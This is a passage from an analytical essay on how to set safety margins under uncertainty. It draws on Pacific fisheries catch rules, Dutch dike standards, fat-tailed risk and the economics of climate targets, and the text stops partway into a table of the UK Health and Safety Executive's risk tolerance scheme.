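American fisheries managers start from two of the quantities described earlier, the overfishing limit and the lower "acceptable biological catch". The overfishing limit is the catch that results from fishing at the rate that gives the largest yield in the long run. Scientists can only estimate it. The council for the Pacific coast assumes that the true limit is scattered around the estimate in a lognormal curve, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and sets

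*acceptable catch* = *overfishing limit* × exp(*zσ*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The council chooses how large a chance of overfishing it will accept, and *z* is the point on the standard bell curve with that much probability below it. For any chance under one half, *z* is negative and the acceptable catch is smaller than the limit. With *σ* = 0.36, the value the council first used for well-studied stocks, the formula gives:

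| Accepted chance of overfishing | *z* | Acceptable catch, as a share of the estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.126 | 0.956 |
| 40% | −0.253 | 0.913 |
| 25% | −0.674 | 0.784 |

The council accepts a 45% chance of overfishing for most well-studied stocks, and federal rules forbid only a chance above 50%. A 45% chance of failure would be reckless for a bridge, but managers can usually reverse a year of overfishing by cutting the catch. The planetary boundaries apply a cruder version of the same idea, with a much lower accepted risk.

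The chance of crossing the limit also doesn't show how far past it the fleet might go. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* makes this objection, and a short calculation supports it. If managers accept a 40% chance of overfishing for two stocks, one with *σ* = 0.36 and one with *σ* = 1.44, the chance that the fleet takes more than one and a half times the true limit is about 8% for the first and 30% for the second.

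The estimate of *σ* came from *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011), which compared 81 assessments of 17 Pacific stocks to see how far scientists had disagreed about the same fish. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting estimated the 1985 spawning stock at between 1.2 and 5.9 million tonnes. On average, the statistical error within a single assessment was 18%, but the spread between assessments of the same stock was 37%. Each assessment's error bars leave out the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

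Ralston and colleagues regarded 0.36 as a lower bound because it left out errors in forecasting and in the ideal rate of fishing. For stocks with less data, the council doubled or quadrupled the figure. A study summarised in the Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* found that the spread between assessments differs by region, so a council elsewhere can't safely use the Pacific value.

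Later estimates of *σ* were higher. *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing* (Privitera-Johnson and Punt, 2019) compared projections of the overfishing limit itself instead of estimates of the stock, and got values from 0.436 to 0.562. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientific committee, which had seen this analysis before publication, recommended raising the starting value to 0.50 and adding 7.5% of that value for each year since the last assessment (*Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values*, 2019). At an accepted 45% chance of overfishing, the deduction for a new assessment rose from 4.4% to 6.1%, and it reaches 10% after ten years.

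The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *2023 and 2024 Groundfish Harvest Specifications Under Default Harvest Control Rules* (2021) list, for example, a 2023 acceptable catch of 785 tonnes for darkblotched rockfish, 8.3% below the estimated limit of 856 tonnes. Scientists had last fully assessed the species in 2017, so its *σ* had grown to about 0.69 by 2023.

The September 2026 draft of the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process for 2027-2028* would further revise the rule by dividing well-studied stocks into three grades, with *σ* of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, depending on the data, the fit of the model and the state of the ecosystem. At a 45% chance, the deductions would be about 3%, 6% and 9%. Stocks for which scientists know little beyond past catches would keep a *σ* of 2.0 and a deduction of 22%. This rule allows a larger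 catch when the evidence is better, which a fixed factor of 100 does not guarantee.

### How American fish have fared

In 2006 Congress required councils to have annual catch limits in place by 2011. Since then, fewer stocks have been subject to overfishing, meaning that boats take fish too fast. New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018) reported 30 of 317 stocks, or about 9%. By the end of 2023 NOAA Fisheries counted 21, a record low. Its *Status of Stocks 2024* reported 23 a year later, or 6% of the 372 stocks whose status was known. Fleets had kept within the annual limit for about 91% of all stocks.

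The number of "overfished" stocks, those with populations already too small, has not improved in the same way. There were 35 in the 2018 report, 47 at the end of 2023 and 42 a year later. Managers have rebuilt 51 stocks since 2000, including Pacific bluefin tuna, which recovered a decade ahead of schedule. But *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a report by the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, cites a NOAA analysis in which 65% of the stocks in rebuilding plans were flat or shrinking. Warmer water and lost habitat can hold a population down even after fishing slows, so a better catch rule might not fix this.

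These figures hardly test whether the accepted chance of 40 or 45% is justified, because for many stocks NOAA Fisheries checks the catch against the estimated overfishing limit. If the estimate is too high, the fleet can overfish and still pass the check.

Councils also often set the legal catch limit far below the acceptable catch for reasons outside the formula, and these decisions provide much of the protection in such cases. In 2011 the acceptable catch of canary rockfish was 96% of the overfishing limit, but Ralston and colleagues report that the legal limit was 17%, because the council was rebuilding the stock. For Dover sole in 2023, the overfishing limit was 63,834 tonnes, the acceptable catch 59,685 and the legal limit 50,000.

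### Weighing the last unit

A fishery council that accepts a 45% chance of overfishing has judged, without writing it down, that overfishing isn't very bad compared with the value of the fish. Economists prefer to put both sides of that judgement into the calculation. Let *x* be the level of some activity, *b* the gain from each unit of it, and *L* the loss if *x* passes the catastrophe line. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the line lies below *x*. The planner then chooses *x* to make

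*bx* − *L* · *F*(*x*)

as large as possible. One more small unit of activity brings in *b*. It also adds *L* · *f*(*x*) to the expected loss, where *f* is the density of *F*, the amount of probability that sits at that particular point. The planner should go on until the two are equal:

*b* = *L* · *f*(*x*)

Suppose the best estimate of the line is 100 and the uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Each unit of activity brings a benefit of 1, the catastrophe does 1,000 of harm, and nobody can push the activity beyond 150. The density has to fall to one thousandth, which happens about 27 units below the best estimate. The best target is therefore *x* ≈ 73, where the chance of crossing the line is 0.33%. The density is also one thousandth at 127, but that is the worst choice, because the planner has almost certainly crossed the line and gained little by it. The example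 needs the cap at 150 because the formula counts the harm from the catastrophe only once. Without a cap, a planner who had crossed the line could carry on until the benefits exceeded 1,000, whereas a real catastrophe would usually end the activity.

The fisheries council's 40% would be a poor choice here because it would allow a target of 97.5, about 25 units higher, and add nearly 400 to the expected loss.

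Now double the uncertainty, to a standard deviation of 20. The best target falls from 73 to 51. Return the uncertainty to 10 and make the catastrophe ten times as bad instead. The target falls only to 65. Many people would expect the tenfold loss to matter more. Solving the condition for a bell curve gives the reason:

*margin* = *σ* × √(2 ln(*L* / (*bσ*√(2π))))

Even a large change in the loss has little effect on the margin, because the loss is inside a logarithm and a square root. The uncertainty has a larger effect because it multiplies the whole expression, and the second *σ*, inside the logarithm, offsets only a little of that. The density drops so fast around 73 that moving another 7.5 units away cuts it tenfold, enough to cancel a tenfold increase in the loss. When the uncertainty doubles, the density curve stretches, and the planner has to go almost twice as far to reach the same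 density.

Research on where the line lies can therefore be very valuable. Halving the standard deviation from 20 to 10 raises the expected net benefit at the best target from about 44 units to about 69.

The planner gets the acceptable chance of crossing from this calculation instead of fixing it beforehand. It is 0.33% in the original case, 0.72% with doubled uncertainty and 0.03% with a tenfold loss. A rule that accepted the same percentage everywhere would be too strict for some dangers and too loose for others.

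### How high to build a dike

After the sea broke through dikes in the south-west Netherlands on 1 February 1953 and killed more than 1,800 people, the Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig made a calculation of this kind for his government. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956) recounts that, until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood anyone had seen at that place. That rule had become untenable because records from Hook of Holland showed that the chance of a high tide roughly halves with every 25 centimetres of height, with no sign of a maximum. Every dike therefore has some chance of failing, and the committee had to decide how small a chance to pay for.

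In his simplest version, every extra metre costs *k* guilders and the sea destroys property worth *V* whenever it rises above the dike. The existing dike has a yearly chance *p* of flooding, and each additional metre divides that chance by e^*a*. Van Dantzig added up the expected losses of all future years, discounted at an interest rate of *δ* per cent. The total cost is lowest when the last centimetre costs as much as it saves, which gives

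*extra height* = (1/*a*) × ln(100*pVa* / (*δk*))

The best height depends on the logarithm of the property's value, just as the earlier example used the logarithm of the loss. With van Dantzig's cautious figure of *a* = 2.6 per metre, doubling the value of everything behind the dike raises the best height by only 27 centimetres. His fuller version allowed for growing wealth and for land and dikes that sink about 70 centimetres a century relative to the sea. It gave a height of about six metres for central Holland.

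*V* should also include deaths, disease, and the shock to a country that loses part of its territory, but he saw no scientific way to put a price on them. He proposed multiplying the material losses by a more or less arbitrary factor that the responsible authorities, not the scientists, would choose. Whether anyone may weigh lives against costs in this way is a separate question.

The Delta Act of 1958 first put flood protection standards for the Dutch coast into law. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* credits van Dantzig's analysis with starting operations research in the country, but describes the choice of standard as ultimately political. By 2014, the legal standards ranged from a 1 in 1,250 chance of flooding per year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague (Kind 2014). The stricter standard in the crowded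 west follows van Dantzig's reasoning, since a flood there would destroy far more.

Later economists found faults in van Dantzig's solution. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called it "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig had kept the chance of a flood the same after every round of dike building, but the value of the property behind the dikes keeps growing. At 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and so does the expected yearly loss, even if the chance of a flood stays the same. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, shows that under some conditions the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss within a fixed band. Engineers then have to make floods rarer as the country gets richer. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* schedules repeated increases in dike height on this basis. TU Delft's textbook chapter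 *Optimization Example* adds that the calculation covers only water flowing over the top of a dike, though dikes can also give way from below.

In 2017 the Netherlands replaced its old flood protection standards. The new ones still draw on cost-benefit analysis, but whatever that analysis shows, nobody behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year.

### When the far tail decides the answer

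Dutch engineers had decades of tide records. Planners who face a catastrophe that has never happened have to guess the shape of the curve, and the best target can depend on a part of it that no data reach. In the example of a line at 100, replace the bell curve with a "fat-tailed" one, whose probability dies away slowly far from the centre. The one used here is Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 10. Near the middle the two are hard to tell apart, since half of the probability lies between 93 and 107 for the bell curve and between 92 and 108 for the other. The best targets differ a great deal:

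| Loss *L* | Bell curve, standard deviation 10 | Bell curve, standard deviation 20 | Fat-tailed curve, scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 51 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 35 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 59 | 22 | 0 |

A hundredfold increase in the loss moves the target by 14 units under the narrower bell curve. Under the fat-tailed curve, the same increase leads the planner to stop the activity altogether. The result that the size of the loss hardly matters therefore depends on assuming a bell curve. In a fat tail, the planner has to go nearly twice as far from the centre to cut the probability density tenfold.

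*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that climate policy faces a fat-tailed distribution of outcomes, in which extremes are more likely than under a bell curve. Scientists have limited evidence for estimating either the most likely outcome or how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, averaging over all the spreads it might have produces a fat tail. Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that each further loss hurts more and that the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything now for a slightly smaller risk. Weitzman called this result a "dismal theorem". An analyst can avoid this absurd result by capping how bad the worst case may be, but the recommended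 policy then depends heavily on the cap.

Nordhaus, whose early model had led him to the 2 °C figure, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of curve matters but thought the theorem holds only under narrow conditions, where the tail is fat enough and harm grows without limit as consumption falls. People don't behave as though harm were unlimited, since they accept small risks of death every day, and societies spend modest sums on guarding against asteroids. He added that a climate catastrophe would require a combination of a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage, and governments that fail to change course as the evidence comes in.

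Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity. But every loss in the table above is finite, and the target still moves from 59 to 0 when the curve changes. Weitzman's more modest claim therefore still holds. If the loss is huge and the tail is unknown, cost-benefit analysis cannot settle the margin, because the answer mostly reflects an assumption about the tail. An engineer faces the same difficulty with the two bridge-loading curves described earlier, which fitted the same data but gave risks of collapse that differed by a factor of twenty.

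### Lines that people find only by crossing them

Nordhaus's point about changing course depends on a warning that arrives in time. Some thresholds may come without one, and then people learn exactly where the threshold is only by crossing it. Before that, they can still rule out the levels they have already passed. If the activity has reached 90 and nothing has happened, the threshold isn't below 90.

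This makes the best target depend on where the planner starts. With the original figures, a planner who starts from zero should stop at 73. Suppose another planner takes over when the activity is already at 90, with no sign of disaster. Going back to 73 would give up 17 units without reducing the risk, since every level up to 90 has turned out to be safe. Going on to 91 would gain 1 unit but add about 29 to the expected loss, so this planner should stay at 90. Earlier planners took a 16% chance of crossing the line on the way, but that past risk doesn't make 90 any more dangerous now.

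Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger (2014) built this kind of learning into a model of the climate and the economy in *Watch Your Step*. Their policymaker doesn't know the temperature at which the climate will tip, but rules out each temperature that the world reaches without tipping. Tipping either makes the planet warm more for a given amount of CO2 or makes CO2 stay in the air longer. The possibility of tipping lowered the best peak temperature by up to 0.5 °C and raised the best carbon tax. The effect on the tax grew over time because further warming takes the world to temperatures it hasn't yet reached.

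The reasoning fails if there is a delay between crossing the threshold and the disaster. An ice sheet can pass the point of no return centuries before most of it has melted, so a decade without disaster at 1.5 °C is little evidence that 1.5 °C is safe. In that case, the planner at 90 would have good reason to retreat.

Stephen Polasky, Aart de Zeeuw and Florian Wagener (2011) studied a different kind of danger in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*. In their model a resource such as a fish stock can suddenly collapse, or start to grow more slowly, and it runs some risk of this at every moment, even if managers hold it at the same level. Staying in one place for a long time is therefore no proof of safety. They found that the right response depends on whether managers can influence the risk:

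- If the risk is lower for a larger stock, and the shift would slow the stock's growth without destroying it, managers should fish less and keep more in the water.
- If the risk is the same whatever they do, and the shift would destroy the stock, they should fish harder, since fish left in the sea may be lost anyway.
- If the risk is lower for a larger stock but the shift would destroy it, the two motives conflict and the answer can go either way.

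In the remaining case, where the risk cannot be controlled and the shift only slows growth, the threat does not change the best catch. A margin is therefore worth a smaller catch only if it reduces the risk.

The two models differ on whether lowering the level after an overshoot helps protect against crossing the line. It does not if the danger depends only on the highest level reached. If the danger depends on how long the level stays high, every year of delay adds to the risk.

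### Margins on top of margins

These calculations assume that one person sets the margin once. In practice, many people work on an estimate, and each analyst may lower it to be safe. Suppose four analysts study the line at 100, each looking at a different source of error: measurement, the model, forecasts, and how well people keep to the rules. The errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5, so their combined standard deviation is 10. If each analyst subtracts 8.2 units to keep the chance of being wrong on the unsafe side at or below 5%, the target ends up at 67.

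If one person had allowed for all four errors together, with the same 5% chance of crossing the line, the deduction would have been 16.4 and the target 84. Adding the four separate deductions gives a target of 67, where the chance is about 1 in 2,000, a hundred times smaller than each analyst intended. Adding them would be correct only if the errors always occurred together and in the same direction, but independent errors partly cancel.

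A minister who mistakes the figure of 67 for the best estimate may subtract another 16.4 and get 51, which is the best target for a planner with twice the uncertainty. The minister could reach that target without deciding to be so cautious.

Van Dantzig faced the same problem with the dikes. He was unsure of at least six quantities, including the cost of building, the rate of sinking and the interest rate. When he gave each its most pessimistic realistic value, he calculated a safe height of 6.73 metres. He judged that combination too pessimistic and thought several more reasonable ones supported about 6.00 metres. The extra 73 centimetres would have made a flood roughly seven times rarer and cost at least 31 million guilders.

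Stacking increases the margin more in toxicology, because the factors are multiplied. A factor of ten for differences between species, another ten for differences between individuals, and the upper values of the extra factors on Clausen and Cantwell's list come to about a million. Each factor may be defensible on its own, but hardly any chemical would need all of them at full size. In 2002 a technical panel of the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended capping the product at 3,000. A cap limits the largest margins, but the margin is still a product of separate judgements.

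A better remedy is to keep the estimate and the margin separate. Each analyst passes on an honest central estimate and spread. Someone combines the spreads, allowing for correlated errors, and a responsible body then publicly subtracts a single margin. The Pacific fisheries rule works this way. Scientists determine *σ*, which Ralston and colleagues call a purely technical matter, and the council makes the policy choice of what chance of overfishing to accept. Before the reform, councils considered scientific and management uncertainty together when they set a catch, so outsiders could not tell how much each had reduced it.

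Hidden margins still returned. The rule made no allowance for the age of an assessment, so scientists sometimes moved an ageing assessment of a well-studied stock into the category for poorer data, which doubled its *σ*. The 2019 revision made this unnecessary by openly increasing *σ* each year.

The separation can never be complete, because estimates contain judgements too. Van Dantzig wrote of the authorities' choice that "part of this ultimate decision already hides itself behind the selection of these constants". In his simple formula, halving the interest rate adds 27 centimetres to a dike, as much as doubling the value of everything behind it, so the choice of interest rate can contain a safety margin that few people would think to look for there.

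## How should protection be weighed against other values?

Van Dantzig's formula for dikes includes a value for human lives, which he left the Dutch authorities to set. Many people doubt that lives and money belong in the same calculation. Economists, conservationists, philosophers and safety regulators have proposed different rules for deciding how much protection to buy, and people using different rules can disagree even when they accept the same facts.

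A hypothetical case shows the differences. A society can keep its present target for a dangerous activity or adopt a lower one. The lower target would cost everyone 2% of their income each year for thirty years, and would cut the chance of a disaster at the end of that time from 3% to 1%.

| Rule | Adopt the lower target if | What else people have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | the harm it can be expected to prevent is worth more than 2% of income | how bad the disaster is, and how much future losses count |
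| Safe minimum standard | the society can bear the cost | what cost is intolerable, and who decides |
| Precautionary principle | disaster is a realistic prospect and the lower target brings no comparable danger | the worst outcome of each choice |
| Rights and justice | the present target puts some people at a risk that nobody may impose on them | who bears the risk, who pays and who benefits |

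### Adding up costs and benefits

Let *d* be the share of income that the disaster would take away for good. The lower target removes two percentage points of probability, so in every year after the thirtieth its expected benefit is 2% of *d*. In each of the first thirty years it costs 2% of income. The two figures of 2% cancel, and if people discount future money at a rate of *r* a year, the lower target is worth its cost when

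*d* > (1 + *r*)³⁰ − 1

At a discount rate of 1%, a permanent loss of 35% of income would justify the lower target. At 2%, the loss would have to be 81%, and above about 2.3%, even losing all later income would not be enough.

This calculation gives a dollar lost by a ruined society the same weight as a dollar lost by a comfortable one. Economists often assume instead that losing half of one's income is equally bad at every income level. Under that assumption, the smallest loss that justifies the lower target falls from 35% to 30% at a discount rate of 1%, and a 90% loss would be enough even at a rate of 4%. Two analysts who agree on the 3%, the 1% discount rate and the size of the disaster can therefore give opposite advice if they weigh losses differently.

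The best-known calculation of this kind is DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that Nordhaus first developed around 1990. It expresses the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming as shares of world output, then finds the policy that gives people the most well-being over time. In the 2016 version, that policy let the world warm by 3.5 °C by 2100. The 2013 version's optimum was about 0.2 °C lower, according to *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*.

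Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) kept the structure of the 2016 model but updated its inputs in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*. Nordhaus has since revised the model himself with the economist Lint Barrage. Their 2023 draft and 2024 published article, both titled *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, give slightly different results.

| Version of DICE | Optimal warming by 2100 |
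|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.5 °C |
| 2020 revision, Nordhaus's discounting | 2.0 °C |
| 2020 revision, median result across 173 experts | 1.8 °C |
| 2020 revision, the median expert's discounting | 1.4 °C |
| 2023 draft | 2.7 °C |
| 2024 article | 2.6 °C |

(The last two figures count warming from 1765, which makes them slightly higher than conventional measures.)

Hänsel and colleagues made their changes one at a time. An updated climate model lowered the optimum from 3.5 °C to just under 3 °C. They then raised the damage at 3 °C of warming from 2.1% of world output to 6.7%, following a newer review of the literature, and the optimum fell to 2.2 °C. Assuming deeper cuts in methane and other gases lowered it to 2.0 °C. They kept Nordhaus's discounting method throughout, so these updates alone brought his model's optimum close to the goal he had found too strict.

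Discounting had the largest effect. In DICE, the discount rate has two parts:

*discount rate* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* measures how much less a person's well-being counts merely because that person lives later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. Nordhaus used 1.5% for *δ* and 1.45 for *η*, while the median answers in a survey of 173 experts were 0.5% and 1. With growth of 2% a year, the discount rates are 4.4% and 2.5%. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $13,500 today with Nordhaus's values and $85,000 with the survey medians.

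Part of this disagreement is ethical. With *δ* at 1.5%, the well-being of someone living in a hundred years counts 77% less than that of someone alive now. With *δ* at 0.5%, it counts 39% less. Nordhaus chose his values to match the returns people accept in markets. Many philosophers and some economists reply that how people treat their own future in markets doesn't settle how they ought to treat other people's. When Hänsel and colleagues ran the model with each expert's own values, 76% of the runs kept warming below 2 °C in 2100 and 32% kept it below 1.5 °C.

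The newer DICE is just as sensitive to the discount rate and the damage estimate. In the 2023 draft, optimal warming falls from 3.0 °C at a discount rate of 5% to 1.85 °C at 1%, and tripling the damage gives an optimum of 1.93 °C.

The damage figure is also partly a matter of judgement. Barrage and Nordhaus put the damage from 3 °C of warming at 3.1% of output. Published studies account for 1.6 points of this and a study of tipping points for 1.0. Barrage and Nordhaus added the last 0.5 themselves, because the studies mostly omit extreme weather, lost species and social unrest. That addition is a small but visible safety margin inside the estimate. They also warn that the formula isn't suitable above 4 °C and doesn't allow for thresholds. Damage in the formula grows with the square of warming, so the optimum passes 2 °C without any jump in damage.

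*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the damage function the most contested part of climate-economy models. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that collapse is impossible in DICE, and tests damage coefficients up to about eighty times Nordhaus's. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares five damage functions, including some in which heat slows economic growth, so losses build up from year to year. *The mortality cost of carbon* counts the deaths that each extra tonne of CO2 causes without pricing a life, but to find an optimal policy it has to convert those deaths into money and discount them.

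For choosing a safety margin, the cost of a stricter limit in DICE is more useful to know than the optimum itself. Barrage and Nordhaus calculate that the present value of everything people will consume is about $6,500 trillion under current policies. The optimal policy adds $119.7 trillion and a 2 °C limit adds $107.3 trillion, so choosing the stricter limit gives up $12.4 trillion, or about 0.2% of the total. If a disaster that the model leaves out would destroy half of this wealth, the 2 °C limit would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that disaster by about 0.4 percentage points.

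This argument favours a lower target even if one accepts Nordhaus's discounting and damage estimates, though the price is uncertain. It was about $24 trillion in the 2023 draft, and both versions assume that every country takes part and charges the same price for emissions, which makes strict limits look cheaper than they would be in practice. The argument also does not justify every lower target. Barrage and Nordhaus found 1.5 °C infeasible because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. Hänsel and colleagues could reach it in 2100 partly because, from 2050 onwards, their model allows people to remove more CO2 from the air than they emit.

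### Keeping the margin unless the cost is intolerable

In the early 1950s, the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed that society set a base level of conservation for soils, forests and wild species, and keep to it. The level should be high enough to prevent irreversible loss but low enough to be cheap. He called it a "safe minimum standard" and compared its cost to an insurance premium. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, count him as the first of several critics within the field who thought that weighing costs and benefits was not cautious enough for resources that people can't replace.

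Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, gave the rule its usual form, which is to avoid extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large". Under this rule, the society in the invented case would adopt the lower target if it could bear a cost of 2% of income. Many countries spend about that much on their armed forces, so most would probably accept that cost. The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the damage or choose a discount rate, which is an advantage when experts disagree about both.

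The rule's own foundation is less firm, though. Economists first justified it as the choice that minimises the largest possible loss. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, showed that this reasoning can also favour extinction. Suppose that protecting a rare plant costs 1 and an untreated disease costs 100. If the plant is known to cure the disease but nobody knows whether the disease will break out, the worst loss is 1 with protection and 100 without it, so people should protect the plant. Now suppose that the disease is already here and nobody knows whether the plant cures it. The worst loss is then 101 with protection, if the plant turns out to be useless, and 100 without it. Minimising the worst loss now means giving up the plant, even though it might have been the cure.

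The rule also doesn't account for how much protection the money buys. It gives the same answer whether spending 2% of income cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1% or only from 3% to 2.9%. Ciriacy-Wantrup's original idea avoids this problem because his safe minimum has to be high enough to prevent the loss, not just make it less likely.

Bishop treats the question of who decides when the cost is intolerable as one of fairness between generations. The people who would pay for protection can vote now, while most of those who would lose the species are not yet born.

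Whether the cost of protection seems tolerable can depend on who is judging it. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protected species in the United States with almost no regard to cost. In 1978 the Supreme Court used it to stop the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the law. The committee refused to exempt the dam in 1979, partly because finishing it would cost more than it was worth even without counting the fish. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway, with a clause in a spending bill. Politicians had rejected a cost that the officials who studied the figures found tolerable. A safe minimum standard needs a body that can declare a cost intolerable, and some safeguard against people who declare it too readily.

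### Preparing for the worst

At a 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a mild form of the *precautionary principle*. It removes one excuse for delay but doesn't specify how much protection to provide. Stronger forms require people to avoid an activity unless somebody can show that it's safe.

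The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find out when a strong form makes sense. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he starts from a rule known as maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, it would keep people from ever crossing a road. Gardiner, who draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, restricts it to cases that meet these conditions:

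- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could end in something unacceptable;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters.

The invented case fails the test because it comes with probabilities. Even if the 3% and the 1% were only guesses, the lower target would not guarantee an acceptable minimum, since disaster could still strike. Maximin would even favour the present target, because disaster leaves a society worse off if it has also paid 2% of its income for thirty years. The example of the useless plant led to the same odd result. A worst-case rule therefore supports a margin only if the margin all but rules out the disaster. If the margin only makes disaster less likely, people need some idea of the probabilities.

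In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power to prevent accidents may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. In the invented case, a society with 2% less income has less to spend on hospitals, so the lower target could also lead to deaths. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He still accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

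Daniel Steel, another philosopher, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the paralysis comes from applying the principle carelessly. He requires a precaution to be proportional to the threat, which involves two tests. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

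A version of the precautionary principle that forbids anything that might cost lives fails the consistency test. It recommends the lower target because the disaster might cost lives, but it also forbids that target because the effect on hospitals might cost lives. A version that applies only where scientists can explain how an action might lead to catastrophe does better. It counts against the present target but not the lower one, because nobody can plausibly explain how a 2% loss of income would end in catastrophe. If the lower target cost 40% of income, someone probably could, and this version would no longer support it.

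Steel's reply answers the charge that precaution always forbids everything, but it doesn't show how wide a margin should be. The lower target leaves a 1% chance of disaster, so the precautionary principle requires lowering the target repeatedly until the next step would risk a catastrophe of its own. Efficiency helps to choose the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but it doesn't determine which level is enough. The principle is most useful for deciding, when the evidence is incomplete, whether a danger deserves a margin at all.

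### Who bears the risk and who pays?

So far the invented case has treated society as a single person. Suppose the disaster would ruin only the people on a low-lying coast, who make up a twentieth of the population and earn half the average income. They receive 2.5% of the society's income, so their ruin would fall far short of the 35% loss needed to justify the lower target under cost-benefit analysis with a discount rate of 1%. Yet the lower target would cut their chance of losing everything from 3% to 1%.

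Small island states made this argument in the climate negotiations when they asked for a limit of 1.5 °C. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, produces less than a millionth of the world's output, so its disappearance would hardly change a global total. DICE models the world as a single economy, so it cannot show who loses. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that they do not claim the distribution of income is fair.

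A defender of cost-benefit analysis can answer that it would be cheaper to keep the present target and compensate the coast if disaster comes, and in the invented case it would be much cheaper. But the argument works only if somebody actually pays, and money can't buy another country for a people that has lost its whole territory. Someone who believes in rights would say that the majority may not impose such a loss, or a high risk of it, just because the majority gains more than the minority loses.

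A rule based on rights must set a limit on acceptable risk, since almost every activity puts somebody in danger. The Earth Commission, an international group of scientists, tried to set such a limit in the "safe and just" boundaries mentioned earlier. It defined significant harm to include lost lives and livelihoods, displacement, and hunger. It estimated that at 1.5 °C of warming, more than 200 million people could face average temperatures that no large population has lived with before, so it set its just limit at 1 °C.

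Poor countries also have a case against strict targets. Hundreds of millions of people still have no electricity, and cheap fossil fuels have lifted other countries out of poverty. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today, so a strict target can require poor people today to make sacrifices for richer people in the future. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, India objected to a promise to "phase out" coal, and governments settled on "phase down".

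A lower target sharpens this conflict. Moving from a 67% to an 83% chance of staying below 2 °C cuts the IPCC's CO2 budget from 1,150 to 900 billion tonnes. Suppose poorer countries need 500 billion tonnes to develop under either budget. The total falls by 22%, but the amount left for everyone else falls by 38%, from 650 to 400 billion tonnes. If richer countries refuse to take the larger cut, meeting the lower target leaves poorer countries with less than they need to develop.

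The Earth Commission combines its upper limits with a minimum that everyone should have, including enough food, water, energy and housing. Some of its researchers, led by Crelis Rammelt, estimated in *Impacts of meeting minimum access on critical earth systems amidst the Great Inequality* (2022) that giving everyone this minimum would put about as much extra pressure on the planet as the richest 1 to 4% of people already do. If that is right, the main conflict is between the needs of the poor and the consumption of the rich, and a strict target doesn't have to block development. Governments would still have to agree on who cuts back.

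The just limit of 1 °C also shows a problem with treating rights as absolute. The world has already passed this limit, so a rule that only forbids crossing it gives no guidance on what to do next. People whose rights a society has failed to protect have further claims, such as help with moving, sea walls, or compensation for what they have lost. In 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund for such losses.

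### Combining a limit with a trade-off

British safety regulators use a scheme that borrows from several of these rules. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first set it out for nuclear power stations in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends it to other industries. The scheme divides risks by a person's yearly chance of being killed:

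| Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
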